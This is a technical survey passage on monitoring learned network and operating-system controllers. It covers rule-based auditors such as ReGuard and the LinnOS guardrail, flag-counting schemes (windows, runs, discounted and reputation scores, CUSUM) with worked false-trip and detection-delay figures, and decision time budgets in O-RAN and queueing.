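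Rules catch bad decisions equally well whether the cause is a botched update or strange traffic, and an engineer can easily see why the monitor flagged a decision. But rules miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. For example, a rule against granting too much will not flag an admission controller that refuses every request.

A rule's threshold also has to trip the monitor while the network is still in the fallback's recoverable region. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which deals with learned control of radio networks, says it is a common error to confuse that region with the larger set of safe states. Suppose a link can carry 1,000 megabits per second, its load is growing by 20 megabits per second every second, and the fallback needs five seconds to slow the traffic. The monitor then has to trip at 900 megabits per second or below, while the link still has spare capacity.

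*SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based auditor on three learned video controllers, including Pensieve, using recorded throughput from Starlink satellite connections. The auditor estimates how much capacity the player can safely rely on and lowers bitrate requests that are too high for that capacity, particularly when little video is buffered. The table shows the results with one fixed rule for all connections. A severe session is one that stalls for more than ten seconds in total.

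| Controller | Severe sessions, no auditor | Severe sessions, with auditor | Decisions corrected | Change in overall quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 38.5% | 12.3% | 11.3% | −1.4% |
| Pensieve | 44.5% | 12.3% | 21.4% | +3.9% |
| Comyco | 34.1% | 11.3% | 8.1% | −2.0% |

The auditor prevented most of the severe sessions. Under the study's scoring formula, however, SABR and Comyco lost slightly more from lower picture quality than they gained from less stalling, so some of the corrections were probably unnecessary. A second auditor, which adapts its rule to the conditions, reduced severe sessions further, to between 8% and 11%, and intervened slightly more often. In one difficult session, it lowered 16 of 48 requests and cut the total stall time from 45 seconds to 4.

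### Rules learned from failures

Writing a rule by hand requires someone to think of the failure first. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes ReGuard, which searches for failures automatically and turns them into rules.

The search needs a definition of failure. A poor result is not enough, because every controller does badly during an outage, and switching to a fallback would gain nothing. ReGuard instead looks for regret, the gap between what the controller achieved and what it could have achieved. For a sequence of network conditions e, the regret is

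R(e) = J(π\*, e) − J(π, e)

where J is the performance score, π is the learned controller, and π\* is the best available alternative under the same conditions. In practice, the alternative is usually the best of several conventional methods. Since a better method might exist, the measured regret is a lower bound on the true one. A separate learned program looks for the conditions that make regret as large as possible, within limits that the operator considers realistic.

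ReGuard tests Sage, a learned congestion controller, by running it and three conventional controllers in separate emulated networks whose links change in step. It then compares Sage's decisions with those of the best-performing conventional controller. Based on this comparison, it labels a state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain", which means leaving the decision alone. It then looks for simple conditions that predict the labels, using thresholds taken from normal operation.

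One of the resulting rules for Pensieve applies when the reserve of downloaded video is in the lowest 10% of its normal range, a recent throughput measurement is also in its lowest 10%, a recent download delay is in its highest 5%, and the next chunk is unusually large. Pensieve must then choose a quality below 750 kilobits per second. In operation, ReGuard checks the rules against the current measurements and changes a decision only when a rule requires it. It never hands control to a fallback, but a trust monitor could count each correction as a flagged decision.

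Hè and colleagues tested ReGuard on Pensieve, Sage and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers. In the conditions the search found, Sage fell short of the best conventional method by 64% on average, and Park by 43%. The first set of rules closed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. After three more rounds of searching and relearning, the average gap was 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult cases could make it much worse.

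A controller can be badly wrong in a situation that looks easy. Under the conditions ReGuard found, Park's controller sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle for 98% of the decisions. Rules that compare the load on each server detect this immediately.

Checking the rules takes little time. It raised Sage's decision time from about 4.1 to about 5 milliseconds, still within the 10 milliseconds between decisions.

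ReGuard can only find failures that its emulated or simulated networks reproduce, and only where some alternative does better. The rules also describe the weaknesses of one version of a controller, so the operator has to repeat the search after each update.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The most reliable way to judge a decision is to observe its result. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the gap between the predicted and observed results doubled on the slippery floor, while disagreement changed in the wrong direction. But the monitor could only measure that gap after the robot had moved. Xie and colleagues' system also uses outcomes, but more slowly. It searches for a repair when more than 1% of sessions are severe, or when the worst 5% stall for more than ten seconds on average.

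Waiting to see a decision's outcome before judging it can let many more bad decisions through. If an admission controller answers 50 requests a second and clients take 30 seconds to reach their full sending rate, the controller will make another 1,500 decisions before the first outcome is clear. It may also be impossible to tell which decision was wrong, because 200 grants that together overload a link might each have been fine without the others.

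Often the outcome is also visible for only one of the two possible decisions. If a traffic filter lets an attack through, the victim will probably notice. If it blocks a flow, nobody learns whether the flow was harmless. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 flows, 20 of them hostile. It blocks 18 of the hostile flows and 50 harmless ones, and the two attacks it missed are eventually discovered. Then a faulty update makes it block everything. Known errors drop from two to zero, so a monitor that relies on them would register an improvement, even though the filter now blocks all 9,980 harmless flows.

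Admission control has the same problem, since nobody learns whether the link could have carried a refused request. Rate control has a milder version of it. A sender that transmits very little sees little loss or delay, and it can discover spare capacity only by sending more. After one sharp drop in capacity, Sage took about nine seconds to regain half of its previous window, while the conventional controller BBR took 0.05 seconds.

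An operator can recover some of the missing evidence by letting through a small random sample of the flows the model marked for blocking. If the sample is one flow in 100, each harmless flow in it represents roughly 100 harmless flows that the model marked. Some attacks will get through too, so the operator should limit how fast the sampled flows can send. Customer complaints also help, but they are slow, and many people give up without complaining.

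Replay is safer where it is possible. ReGuard runs other methods under the same conditions to measure what they would have achieved, and Xie and colleagues replay recorded throughput. Replay works well for video, because the recording shows roughly how long a larger or smaller chunk would have taken to download. Replay can't show whether a blocked flow was hostile, because the sender never got to send the rest.

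### Rare errors and false flags

Even a good monitor will mostly flag good decisions if bad ones are rare. Suppose 0.2% of decisions are bad, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 decisions, 200 are bad, and the monitor flags 180 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 good ones. In total, it flags 1,178 decisions, or about 1.2%, and only about 15% of those flagged are bad.

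Reducing false flags raises the share of flagged decisions that are bad far more than catching more bad decisions does. If the monitor flagged all 200 bad decisions, the share would rise to just 17%. If it instead flagged only 0.1% of good decisions, the share would rise to 64%. An operator could try to reduce false flags by flagging only decisions that fail two tests. If each test had the original error rates and their mistakes were independent, about 94% of the flagged decisions would be bad, though the monitor would catch 81% of bad decisions instead of 90%. But mistakes are rarely independent. For example, an unusual but harmless surge in traffic could easily trigger both a novelty detector and an ensemble.

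Blocking every decision flagged by the original test would stop 180 bad decisions but also 998 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad decision does at least five and a half times as much harm as blocking a good one, which may be true for an attack filter but is unlikely for a video player.

Flagged decisions are more useful as evidence about the model as a whole. If a fault makes 20% of decisions bad and the monitor still catches 90% of them, it will flag 18.8% of all decisions, 16 times the usual 1.2%. A milder fault that makes 1% of decisions bad raises the flagged share to only 1.9%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

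## Counting untrustworthy decisions against a limit

A monitor that flags individual decisions also needs a rule for when the flags justify a trip. The rules in use all count flags, but they differ in how long each flag counts and how much extra weight they give to flags that come close together.

One example can illustrate all the rules. A learned admission controller makes 100 decisions a second. The monitor flags 1% of them while the controller works normally, and a fault then raises the flagged share to 5%. The example treats the 1% as exact and all flags as alike, although in practice an operator knows the healthy rate only roughly and may want to count late decisions as flagged too. It also assumes, to begin with, that flags are independent, so a flag on one decision does not change the chance of a flag on the next. The average time between false trips and the average detection delay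 then describe how well a rule works.

### Totals and windows

The simplest rule is to keep a running total, C, of flagged decisions. Let x be 1 for a flagged decision and 0 for any other. After each decision the monitor sets C ← C + x, and it trips when C reaches the limit. With a limit of 50, a faulty controller reaches it in about 10 seconds, and a healthy one, at one flag a second, reaches it in about 50 seconds. Raising the limit to 5,000 only delays the false trip to 83 minutes.

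The operator could reset the total every hour, but then the time taken to detect a fault would depend on when it starts. A healthy controller collects about 3,600 flags in an hour, give or take 60, so a limit of 3,900 would almost never cause a false trip. A fault that is present from the start of the hour takes 13 minutes to reach the limit. One that starts half an hour in takes seven minutes, because 1,800 healthy flags are already in the total. One that starts in the last minute doesn't reach the limit before the total resets to zero.

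A window avoids this by covering only the most recent decisions. The monitor counts the flags W among the last w decisions and trips when W reaches k. If p is the chance of a flag, then

P(W ≥ k) = Σ C(w, j) pʲ (1 − p)ʷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to w,

where C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose j decisions out of w. For a window of 100 and a limit of five, this chance is 0.34% for the healthy controller and 56% for the faulty one. If the monitor judges each second's 100 decisions as a separate batch, it makes a false trip about every five minutes and detects the fault in about two seconds.

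"Five in the last 100" can also mean a window that slides forward with every decision. A sliding window also catches clusters of flags that straddle two batches, so it trips more often, roughly every minute and a half with the healthy controller. An engineer who calculates the limit for batches but builds a sliding window will get more than three times as many false trips as expected.

Five minutes between false trips is far too short for most purposes. Raising the batch limit from five to seven increases it to 3.9 hours, while the detection delay grows only to about 4.5 seconds. This tradeoff is worthwhile and typical of windows. Near the right limit, raising the limit by one or two flags makes false trips much rarer and delays detection by a few seconds.

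### Flags in a row

Another common rule trips after m flags in a row. Rotman and colleagues, for instance, required three consecutive out-of-distribution verdicts before the fallback took over. The average number of decisions until the first run of m flags is

(1 − pᵐ) / ((1 − p) pᵐ).

For a run of three, this gives about 1.01 million decisions at the healthy rate, or 2.8 hours. At the faulty rate it gives 8,420 decisions, or 84 seconds, by which time the monitor has flagged about 420 decisions without tripping. The rule is slow because a single unflagged decision resets the count, and under this fault 95% of decisions are unflagged. If the monitor flagged 90% of decisions, a run of three would take only about four decisions on average. Counting runs therefore works well for detecting a model that fails completely but very poorly for detecting one that has become somewhat worse.

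Mobile phones use counters of this kind to decide when they have lost their connection. In the 5G standards, written by the industry body 3GPP, a phone regularly estimates the error rate it would get when decoding the control channel. A rate above 10% counts as "out of sync", and one below 2% as "in sync". After a set number of consecutive out-of-sync results, the phone starts a timer. If enough consecutive in-sync results arrive before the timer runs out, the phone stops the timer and keeps the connection. Otherwise it declares a radio-link failure and tries to reconnect.

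The timer gives a brief disturbance, such as a passing lorry, time to end. This works only because nearly every measurement is bad when the link has really failed. Suppose the admission monitor started a one-second timer after three flags in a row and cancelled it after ten unflagged decisions in a row. Under the 5% fault, such a run of ten would almost always occur within that second, so the monitor would almost never trip.

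To detect the loss of a radio beam, the standards use a counter that good measurements do not reset by themselves. Each bad measurement adds one to the count and restarts a timer, and the count returns to zero only if the timer runs out before the next bad measurement. In the example, a timer of ten decisions and a limit of five flags give a false trip every 3.7 hours and detect the fault in 13 seconds. This is much faster than waiting for three flags in a row, with slightly fewer false trips, but slower than the batch of 100.

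### Scores that fade

Instead of dropping a flag from the count all at once, the monitor can let its weight fade. A discounted score q follows the update

q ← q + a(x − q),

where a is a small number that sets how fast old decisions lose weight. Bogdan (2026), in *Predicting, Fast and Slow*, uses this update with a = 1/64 to track how often a solid-state drive has recently been slow to answer. At that setting, the weight of a flag halves every 44 decisions, or 0.44 seconds in the example.

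That is too short for a 5% fault. The score averages 0.01 for a healthy controller and 0.05 for a faulty one, but three flags in quick succession lift it from 0.01 to about 0.056. With a = 1/1,000, the same three flags lift it only to 0.013, but the score then takes about seven seconds to climb halfway to its faulty level. Choosing a window's length involves the same compromise, but here the monitor stores only one number instead of the last 100 or 1,000 results.

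Reputation systems, which online markets use to rate sellers, offer a score with a firmer statistical meaning. After r good decisions and s bad ones, the beta reputation score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the expected share of good decisions if every share from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any decisions were seen. Ouattara and colleagues split a score into trust, distrust and uncertainty. With their weight W set to 2, this score equals the trust plus half the uncertainty. A new controller starts at 0.5, and its score moves quickly at first. It needs 48 good decisions without a bad one to reach 0.98, so a monitor with a limit of 0.98 has to wait for some evidence before applying it.

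A long record causes the opposite problem by making the score slow to react. After a healthy hour, the example controller has 356,400 unflagged decisions and 3,600 flagged ones, and a score of 0.99. If the fault starts then, the score takes another 20 minutes to fall to 0.98. After a healthy day, it would take eight hours. Unflagged decisions made before a botched update are no evidence of the controller's condition after it, yet they delay the trip. The usual remedy is to multiply r and s by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new decision. With 0.999, the record never amounts to more than about 1,000 decisions, and the score reacts about as fast as the discounted score with a = 1/1,000.

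*A trust management framework for software-defined network applications* (Yao and Yan, 2020) describes a discounted score for programs that give instructions to a network controller. The new score is 0.2 times the old one, plus 0.2 times a figure based on reports from other controllers, plus 0.6 times a figure based on throughput, packet loss and delay in the network. A new program starts at 0.8, and the controller installs a program only if its score is above 0.5.

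Yao and Yan tested three load-balancing programs on two small simulated networks and updated the scores every six hours. The good program scored about 0.82. A poor one that sent packets on needless detours scored between 0.64 and 0.69, and a malicious one that regularly dropped or delayed packets scored between 0.33 and 0.46. The limit of 0.5 therefore caught the malicious program but not the poor one. The scores also depend on the chosen weights, so an operator who changes the weights has to set the limit again. When Yao and Yan moved a tenth of the weight from measured performance to other controllers' reports, the good program's score fell to about 0.75 because few reports had come in, although the program performed no worse. With an update every six hours, the admission controller in the example could make more than two million decisions before its score changed.

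### Adding up the evidence

None of these rules uses the size of the fault that the operator wants to catch. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does. For each decision the monitor compares how likely the result would be under the fault with how likely it would be in normal operation, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

- for a flagged decision, z = ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 1.609;
- for an unflagged one, z = ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ −0.041.

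It then updates a sum by S ← max(0, S + z) and trips when S reaches a limit h. Each flagged decision raises the sum by as much as 39 unflagged decisions lower it. In normal operation the sum keeps falling back to zero, and under the fault it rises by about 0.041 per decision on average.

If flags are independent and the healthy rate is correct, the average number of decisions between false trips is known to be at least eʰ. To average at least a million decisions, or 2.8 hours, between false trips, the operator sets h to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The fault then takes about 337 decisions (13.8/0.041) to detect, or a little over three seconds.

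The guarantee is very cautious. In this example, a limit of 13.8 gives an average time between false trips of about eight days. Lowering the limit to 9.6 reduces that to roughly three hours and cuts the detection delay to 2.2 seconds. Waiting for a run of three untrustworthy decisions makes false trips about as rare as the 9.6 limit does, but detection takes nearly 40 times as long.

The max(0, …) in the update keeps the sum from going negative. Without it, an hour of healthy operation would drive the sum down to about −8,900, and the fault would then need 36 minutes to bring it back up to the limit. The undiscounted reputation score has the same inertia.

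But leaving out the reset allows a stronger guarantee. With a limit of 13.8 and no reset, the chance that a healthy controller ever causes a trip is at most one in a million, however long it runs. CUSUM guarantees only an average time between false trips, so one will eventually occur. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor with the stronger kind of guarantee. A barrier certificate is a function meant to show that a controller keeps a system within safe states, and the monitor checks for evidence that a learned certificate no longer holds. It keeps the chance of a false alarm below a set level for a whole episode, whenever the episode ends. This suits a robot that performs a task and stops. A network controller runs for months, so its operator would have to divide the time into episodes, and each one would add another small chance of a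 false trip.

CUSUM also depends on the fault the engineer designed it to detect. With these weights, the sum rises on average only if more than 2.5% of decisions are flagged. If a fault raises the share from 1% to 2%, the sum still tends to fall, and the monitor trips only by chance. But if half of all decisions are flagged, the sum reaches 13.8 in about 18 decisions.

Real faults may also grow gradually. In *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues tested Sinan, a learned program that assigns computing power to the parts of an online service. They added 50 users every two minutes. Up to 150 users, the load Sinan had trained on, the service almost never missed its performance targets. The share of misses then rose to 5% at 200 users and to more than 22% at 450. A CUSUM designed for a small increase would begin to climb early in such a decline, while one designed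 for a collapse would not climb until misses were common.

### Flags that come in clusters

So far we have assumed that each flag is independent of the last, which is rarely true in a network. A surge in traffic affects hundreds of requests in a row. Some monitors add further dependence. For example, the novelty detector that Rotman and colleagues used takes several recent measurements as input, so successive results are based on mostly the same data. Three flags in a row are then much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

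Suppose the healthy rate is still 1%, but each flag has an even chance of being followed immediately by another. Flags now come in runs averaging two flags, and a new run starts every two seconds on average. A quarter of these runs reach a length of three, so a healthy controller produces three flags in a row about every eight seconds, compared with every 2.8 hours when flags are independent.

The table shows what the same clustering does to the other rules. The delays are for independent flags.

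| Rule | Average time between false trips, independent flags | Detection delay | Average time between false trips, clustered flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of 50 | 50 seconds | 10 seconds or less | 50 seconds |
| Five flags in a batch of 100 | 5 minutes | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Seven flags in a batch of 100 | 3.9 hours | 4.5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Three flags in a row | 2.8 hours | 84 seconds | 8 seconds |
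| Five flags, each within ten decisions of the last | 3.7 hours | 13 seconds | 27 seconds |
| CUSUM, limit 9.6 | 3 hours | 2.2 seconds | Under a minute |
| CUSUM, limit 13.8 | 8 days | 3.3 seconds | 2 minutes |

The running total is the only method unaffected, but it was already useless. CUSUM does no better than the others because its weights treat each flag as independent evidence. A run of nine flags is enough to raise it from zero to 13.8, and the eʰ guarantee no longer applies. An engineer who takes a limit from a textbook formula and checks only that the flag rate in healthy operation is 1% could expect a false trip once a week and get one every two minutes.

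One remedy is to check only every tenth decision. In this example, the chance of a flag ten decisions after another flag is 1.1%, barely above the usual 1%, so the sampled decisions are nearly independent and the formulas work again. However, the delay becomes ten times as long, about 22 seconds for the CUSUM with a limit of 9.6.

Another remedy is to count a run of flags as a single event. This keeps all the data, but a controller that fails completely produces one endless run, which counts as only one event. The monitor therefore needs a second limit, on the length of a run. Even with this much clustering, a run of 20 flags would occur by chance only about once every 12 days, while a complete failure would produce one in a fifth of a second.

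### Guardrails and the LinnOS example

Operating system researchers face the same problem as network engineers, and some have fully specified a count limit. An operating system makes many small, fast decisions, such as which program to run next, and learned models can make some of them better than the usual fixed rules do. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called Guardrails to constrain such models.

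A guardrail specifies a property the system should have and one or more actions to take when the system lacks it. Some properties concern the model's inputs, such as whether they resemble the training data. Others concern its outputs, such as whether they are within allowed bounds and whether similar inputs give similar outputs. The rest concern the whole system, including whether the model's decisions beat a simple alternative, whether the overhead of running the model exceeds its benefit, and whether every program gets a fair share.

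To state a property, a developer writes a trigger and a rule. The trigger sets when the rule is checked, either at fixed intervals or whenever the system calls a particular function. The rule is a condition such as "latency is at most 20 milliseconds". When the rule is violated, four actions are available: record the violation, replace the model with a fallback, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other tasks to free resources. The framework is meant to turn this description automatically into a monitor that runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

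Separating the trigger from the rule lets a developer change how often the monitor checks without changing the rule. It also makes it easy to overlook that the checking frequency affects how strict the limit is. In the example of 100 decisions a second, checking a sliding window after every decision caused more than three times as many false trips as checking it once a second.

Saxena and colleagues apply the framework to LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state drive will answer a request quickly or slowly. If LinnOS predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy of the data. The relevant error is a false submit, which they define in the paper's slides as a request that the model predicted would be fast but that turned out slow.

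The guardrail checks once a second whether the false-submit rate exceeds 5%. If it does, the guardrail sets the variable ml_enabled to false, and the system goes back to its default behaviour. The only changes LinnOS needs are to check ml_enabled before it uses a prediction and to keep the false-submit rate up to date in a shared store.

The plot shows a moving average of request times for one run, with and without the guardrail. After the guardrail trips partway through, requests take less time on average than under LinnOS alone. So in that run, the rule detected a model that was doing worse than the default behaviour. There is no run with a healthy model, so the plot can't show how often the rule would trip on one. The time axis has no units, so the detection delay is unknown, and there is no comparison with limits of 2% or 10%.

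The rule also doesn't specify the period over which LinnOS calculates the rate, and its effect depends on that period. Suppose LinnOS restarts the calculation every second and the healthy rate is 1%. On a drive that handles 10,000 requests a second, a healthy model will practically never exceed the 5% limit, but neither will a model with a fault that raises its rate to 4%. In a quiet period with ten requests a second, a single false submit makes the rate 10%, so the guardrail turns off a healthy model about every ten seconds. Calculating the rate over a fixed number of requests would avoid this, but collecting them would take longer when traffic is light.

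The listing also has no code to turn the model back on. LinnOS makes no predictions while the model is off, so it would need a shadow mode like the rover's before it could re-enable it.

A more basic weakness is that the guardrail counts only false submits, which are slow reads that the model called fast. A model that predicted a slow answer for every request would have a false-submit rate of zero, just as the traffic filter that blocked every flow had no known errors. Bogdan found a bias towards "slow" in Heimdall, a newer learned controller that does the same job. On 57 recorded workloads, Heimdall typically called 52% of reads slow when 30% were. A median of 42% of its guesses were wrong, and typically 73% of the wrong ones were fast reads that it had called slow. A false-submit count would miss all of those. The guardrail would probably still trip, since the remaining errors come to about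 a tenth of all reads, but its count would badly understate how often the model was wrong.

### Work since Guardrails

Guardrails does not seem to have moved far beyond the prototype. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS overview of the larger project it belongs to, still lists monitors inside the kernel as a research direction and refers only to the 2025 paper. A network operator who runs separate monitors for separate models would also face the problem that paper left open, that several guardrails could set each other off in turn.

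*Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (2026) describes a related design with more than two modes, in which a model runs outside the kernel and sends it recommendations. In recommendation mode, the kernel follows them once the model is mature and does better than human-made rules. If the recommendations become inefficient, the kernel can drop back to a learning mode, where it tries them on only some operations to see how good they are. In an emergency, it ignores them. Dropping back to learning mode is less disruptive than switching completely to the fallback, and it keeps producing the evidence needed to restore the model. An operator could therefore set a lower limit on untrustworthy decisions for this first step. However, the design doesn't specify a numerical threshold for when recommendations are inefficient enough to trigger the switch.

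3GPP's Release 18 study of learned models for mobile radio links, which can for example predict the best beam for a phone, describes monitoring the accuracy of the predictions, the performance of the link and changes in the input data. The possible responses include deactivating the model, switching to another one and falling back to the conventional method. Because it was a study, it set no binding limit on errors comparable to the counters used for a lost link. Counting errors in beam prediction is also difficult in practice, because the phone has to measure all the beams to check whether a prediction was right, and the model is meant to avoid those measurements.

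Gohil and colleagues regard Guardrails as the work closest to their own, but they object that someone has to write its rules, which is hard when the desired behaviour is difficult to state. Their system instead estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system ignores that prediction and uses a fallback for that decision only. It keeps no count of these predictions, so it never switches the model off and doesn't have to decide when to let it return.

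A count of their flags would be unreliable because it depends on how distance is measured. For Heimdall, they flagged requests that lay farther from the centre of the training data than 90% of the training examples. They tried both straight-line distance and Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how the inputs vary together. On the same workloads, they flagged an average of 5.22% of requests using straight-line distance and 17.25% using Mahalanobis distance. A count limit of 10% would typically leave the model on with the first measure and switch it off with the second.

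It is also unclear whether these flags pick out the wrong predictions. Gohil and colleagues judged the flags by how much they reduced delay. When the system sent flagged requests to both drives and took the first answer, the 99.9th-percentile delay fell by 56% or 57%. Bogdan rebuilt the two distance measures from their description and compared the flags with the actual errors. Predictions flagged by straight-line distance were wrong only 4 percentage points more often than those it did not flag. The longest delays also fell by much less, between 3% and 24%, though the drives and workloads were different.

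Bogdan also tested nine uncertainty estimators by how well they ranked wrong guesses above right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their median scores ran from 0.46 to 0.52. A discounted count of how often recent reads had been slow, which used no information about the read being judged, scored 0.60. Heimdall's errors were mostly a steady bias towards "slow", which shows up in a count of outcomes but not as uncertainty.

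Keeping a separate count for each kind of situation did better still. Bogdan's table sorts reads into 4,096 entries by their size, how much data is already waiting, how old the oldest waiting request is, and whether the drive has just been idle. Each entry holds its own discounted score. The table scored 0.68, and looking up an entry takes 21 nanoseconds. The advantage is modest and did not carry over reliably to other controllers. On two other tasks, with models Bogdan had trained on real outcomes, the table did worse than the model's own confidence on one and only slightly better on the other.

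Separate counts could also help a trust monitor expose a fault that affects only some decisions. Suppose one type of request makes up 2% of what the admission controller handles, and a fault causes the monitor to flag half of these. The overall flagged share rises from 1% to just under 2%, too small a change for the CUSUM described above to detect reliably. A separate CUSUM for that type would receive two requests a second and reach the limit of 13.8 after about 18 of them, or nine seconds. But if the operator divided all requests among 50 such counters, a fault that raised the flagged share of every type to 5% would take nearly three minutes on average to show up in any particular one. The overall count is therefore still worth keeping.

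## Requiring decisions within a time budget

A monitor that only counts bad decisions misses good ones that come too late, so it also needs a time budget. Nokia's claims include a time budget but don't specify what it covers or what should happen to a request when the time runs out.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The time a model spends computing is easy to measure, but it is often a small part of the delay. The whole delay has five parts:

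- measurement, in which the controller collects the state of the network;
- queueing, while the request waits for the model to finish earlier ones;
- model computation;
- checking, by the trust monitor or a filter;
- delivery, in which the instruction travels to the equipment and takes effect.

Suppose a decision has a budget of 50 milliseconds, and these parts take 15, 10, 5, 3 and 20 milliseconds. The total is 53 milliseconds, so the decision is 3 milliseconds late. The model takes only 5 of those milliseconds, so doubling its speed would save 2.5 milliseconds and the decision would still be late.

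Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review systems that use language models and similar tools to interpret requests for network changes. They time each request from its arrival, recording when it leaves the queue, when the controller accepts a decision, when the equipment acknowledges that decision, and when a test confirms the result.

In one experiment, researchers fixed the action in advance and delayed it by half a second to see how much it matters where timing stops. On a ring of eight routers, the delay made up 92% of the time until the software accepted the new setting, but only 47% of the time until traffic followed the new route. When the action was to move or enlarge an application running on two servers, the corresponding shares were 99% and 23%.

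A trust monitor that measures decision time only up to the model's answer will not detect good answers that take effect too late. Measuring up to the confirmed result includes that delay, but slow routers can then cause the monitor to switch off a healthy model. Recording the time of every stage lets the monitor distinguish a slow model from delays after it answers.

### Real budgets and measured times

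O-RAN, a set of open standards for the radio part of a mobile network, sets the best-known time budget in this field. Its near-real-time controller runs control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. A separate controller handles slower loops, and the radio equipment handles faster ones.

Belter and Głąbowski warn that no single step can use the full length of the loop, because decision, checking and enforcement must all fit within it. In a 100-millisecond loop where enforcement takes 20 milliseconds and checking takes 10, the model has at most 70 milliseconds to decide, and less if requests queue.

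Language models have difficulty meeting such time budgets. Li and colleagues used new measurements from 57 cells to reanalyse a study in which several models turned requests into radio policies. The table shows how long each model took to return an answer across 300 requests. Jev is the decision engine that the review examines most closely.

| Model | Median | 99th percentile | Within 100 ms | Within 1 s |
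|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | 0.28 s | 0.43 s | 0% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.52 s | 0.98 s | 0% | 99.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.13 s | 4.20 s | 0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.22 s | 4.12 s | 0% | 0% |

Even the fastest of these suits only the slow end of the near-real-time range. Smaller learned controllers are much faster. Sage, for example, takes about 5 milliseconds per decision even with ReGuard's rules added.

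In the radio study, passing a policy from one controller to the other took 15 to 19 milliseconds, and passing it on to the base station took 2 or 3. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) reports much slower delivery in an O-RAN test with AI agents, where writing new settings into the base station's software took a median of 265 milliseconds over 750 deliveries, and never less than 217. The agents acted every five seconds and collecting measurements took about another second, so the estimate for the whole loop was about seven seconds. Delivery was slow partly because the software had to reload a file, and a production system with a standard interface might be faster.

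Few studies report enough to show whether a learned controller meets its time budget. Li and colleagues sorted the literature into 139 groups of related papers. In 50 of these groups, researchers claim that their system fits a control loop or time budget, but only four of the 50 support the claim with matching measurements. In all four, a rule or solver computes part of the answer. The other 46 systems may still be fast enough, but their published results don't show it.

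Missing a standard loop time is not always harmful. In the radio study's main experiment, models too slow for the near-real-time loop caused no clear loss of service quality. A time budget should reflect how long a decision stays useful, which may be longer than the standard loop time.

### Averages, percentiles and the worst case

A controller's mean decision time does not show how often it misses its time budget. Suppose the budget is 10 milliseconds, and 98% of decisions take 3 milliseconds while the other 2% take 60. The mean is 4.1 milliseconds, well within the budget, but at 100 decisions a second the controller misses the budget an average of twice a second. The mean can also exceed the budget when nearly all decisions meet it. If one decision in 1,000 takes a minute and the rest take 3 milliseconds, the mean is 63 milliseconds, although 99.9% of decisions are on time.

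A high percentile is more informative, if it is high enough. In the first example, the 95th percentile is 3 milliseconds and the 99th is 60. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety filter for AI agents, reports a similar gap. The filter's 90th-percentile delay stayed below its 100-millisecond target at every load tested, but the 99th percentile rose above the target at 30 requests a second.

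Requiring the 99th percentile of decision time to be at most 10 milliseconds is the same as allowing at most 1% of decisions to take longer than that. Counting slow decisions is easier than tracking a percentile, because the monitor only has to compare each decision's time with the budget and count those that exceed it.

The count also matters because a percentile may rest on little evidence. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.7-Flash had a lower median time than Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (0.81 seconds against 0.92) but a much higher 99th percentile (7.9 seconds against 1.4). Each figure comes from 81 requests, so the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the slowest one or two.

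A worst-case limit is hard to verify by measurement, because the slowest time in a log tends to rise as the log grows. At 100 decisions a second, a delay that affects one decision in a million will occur about every 2.8 hours, and a short test will probably miss it. Engineers who need a firm limit calculate it from the program and the processor. The calculation is feasible for a small neural network that does the same arithmetic for every input. It is much harder for a language model, because its answers vary in length and an attacker may be able to slow it down. It is also hard when a model shares a processor with other programs.

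### Decisions that never return

All these figures are misleading if the log contains only completed decisions. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, and the model answers 950 of them in 4 milliseconds each but hangs on the other 50. The log contains 950 decisions, all on time. If the fault spreads to half the requests, the log contains 500 decisions, still all on time.

Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the number of arrivals:

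share on time = requests that reach the endpoint within the budget / all requests that arrive

A request that never reaches the endpoint then counts as a miss. This happened in the radio study, where only 203 of 210 requests had both an acknowledgement and a recorded change in the network's measurements.

To apply this formula, the monitor has to open a record and start a timer when each request arrives. If the timer reaches the budget, the monitor records a miss without waiting for the decision. This also speeds up detection. With a budget of 10 milliseconds, the monitor can count a decision that would have taken a minute as late after 10 milliseconds.

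Test programs can hide delays in a similar way. If a model freezes for one second while 100 requests a second are arriving, the freeze delays about 100 requests. But a test program that waits for each answer before sending the next request will send only one during the freeze and log a single slow decision.

### Slow models and long queues

A decision may be late because of heavy load, even if the model is as fast as ever. The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which requests arrive at random and a single server handles them in order, with service times that follow an exponential distribution. If λ requests arrive per second and the server can handle μ per second, the chance that a request takes longer than t, including the wait, is

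P(T > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t), as long as λ is less than μ.

A learned controller that needs 5 milliseconds per decision on average can handle up to 200 requests a second. Even though the model's speed doesn't change, the share of decisions that miss a 50-millisecond budget rises with load, from 0.7% at 100 requests a second to 8% at 150 and 37% at 180.

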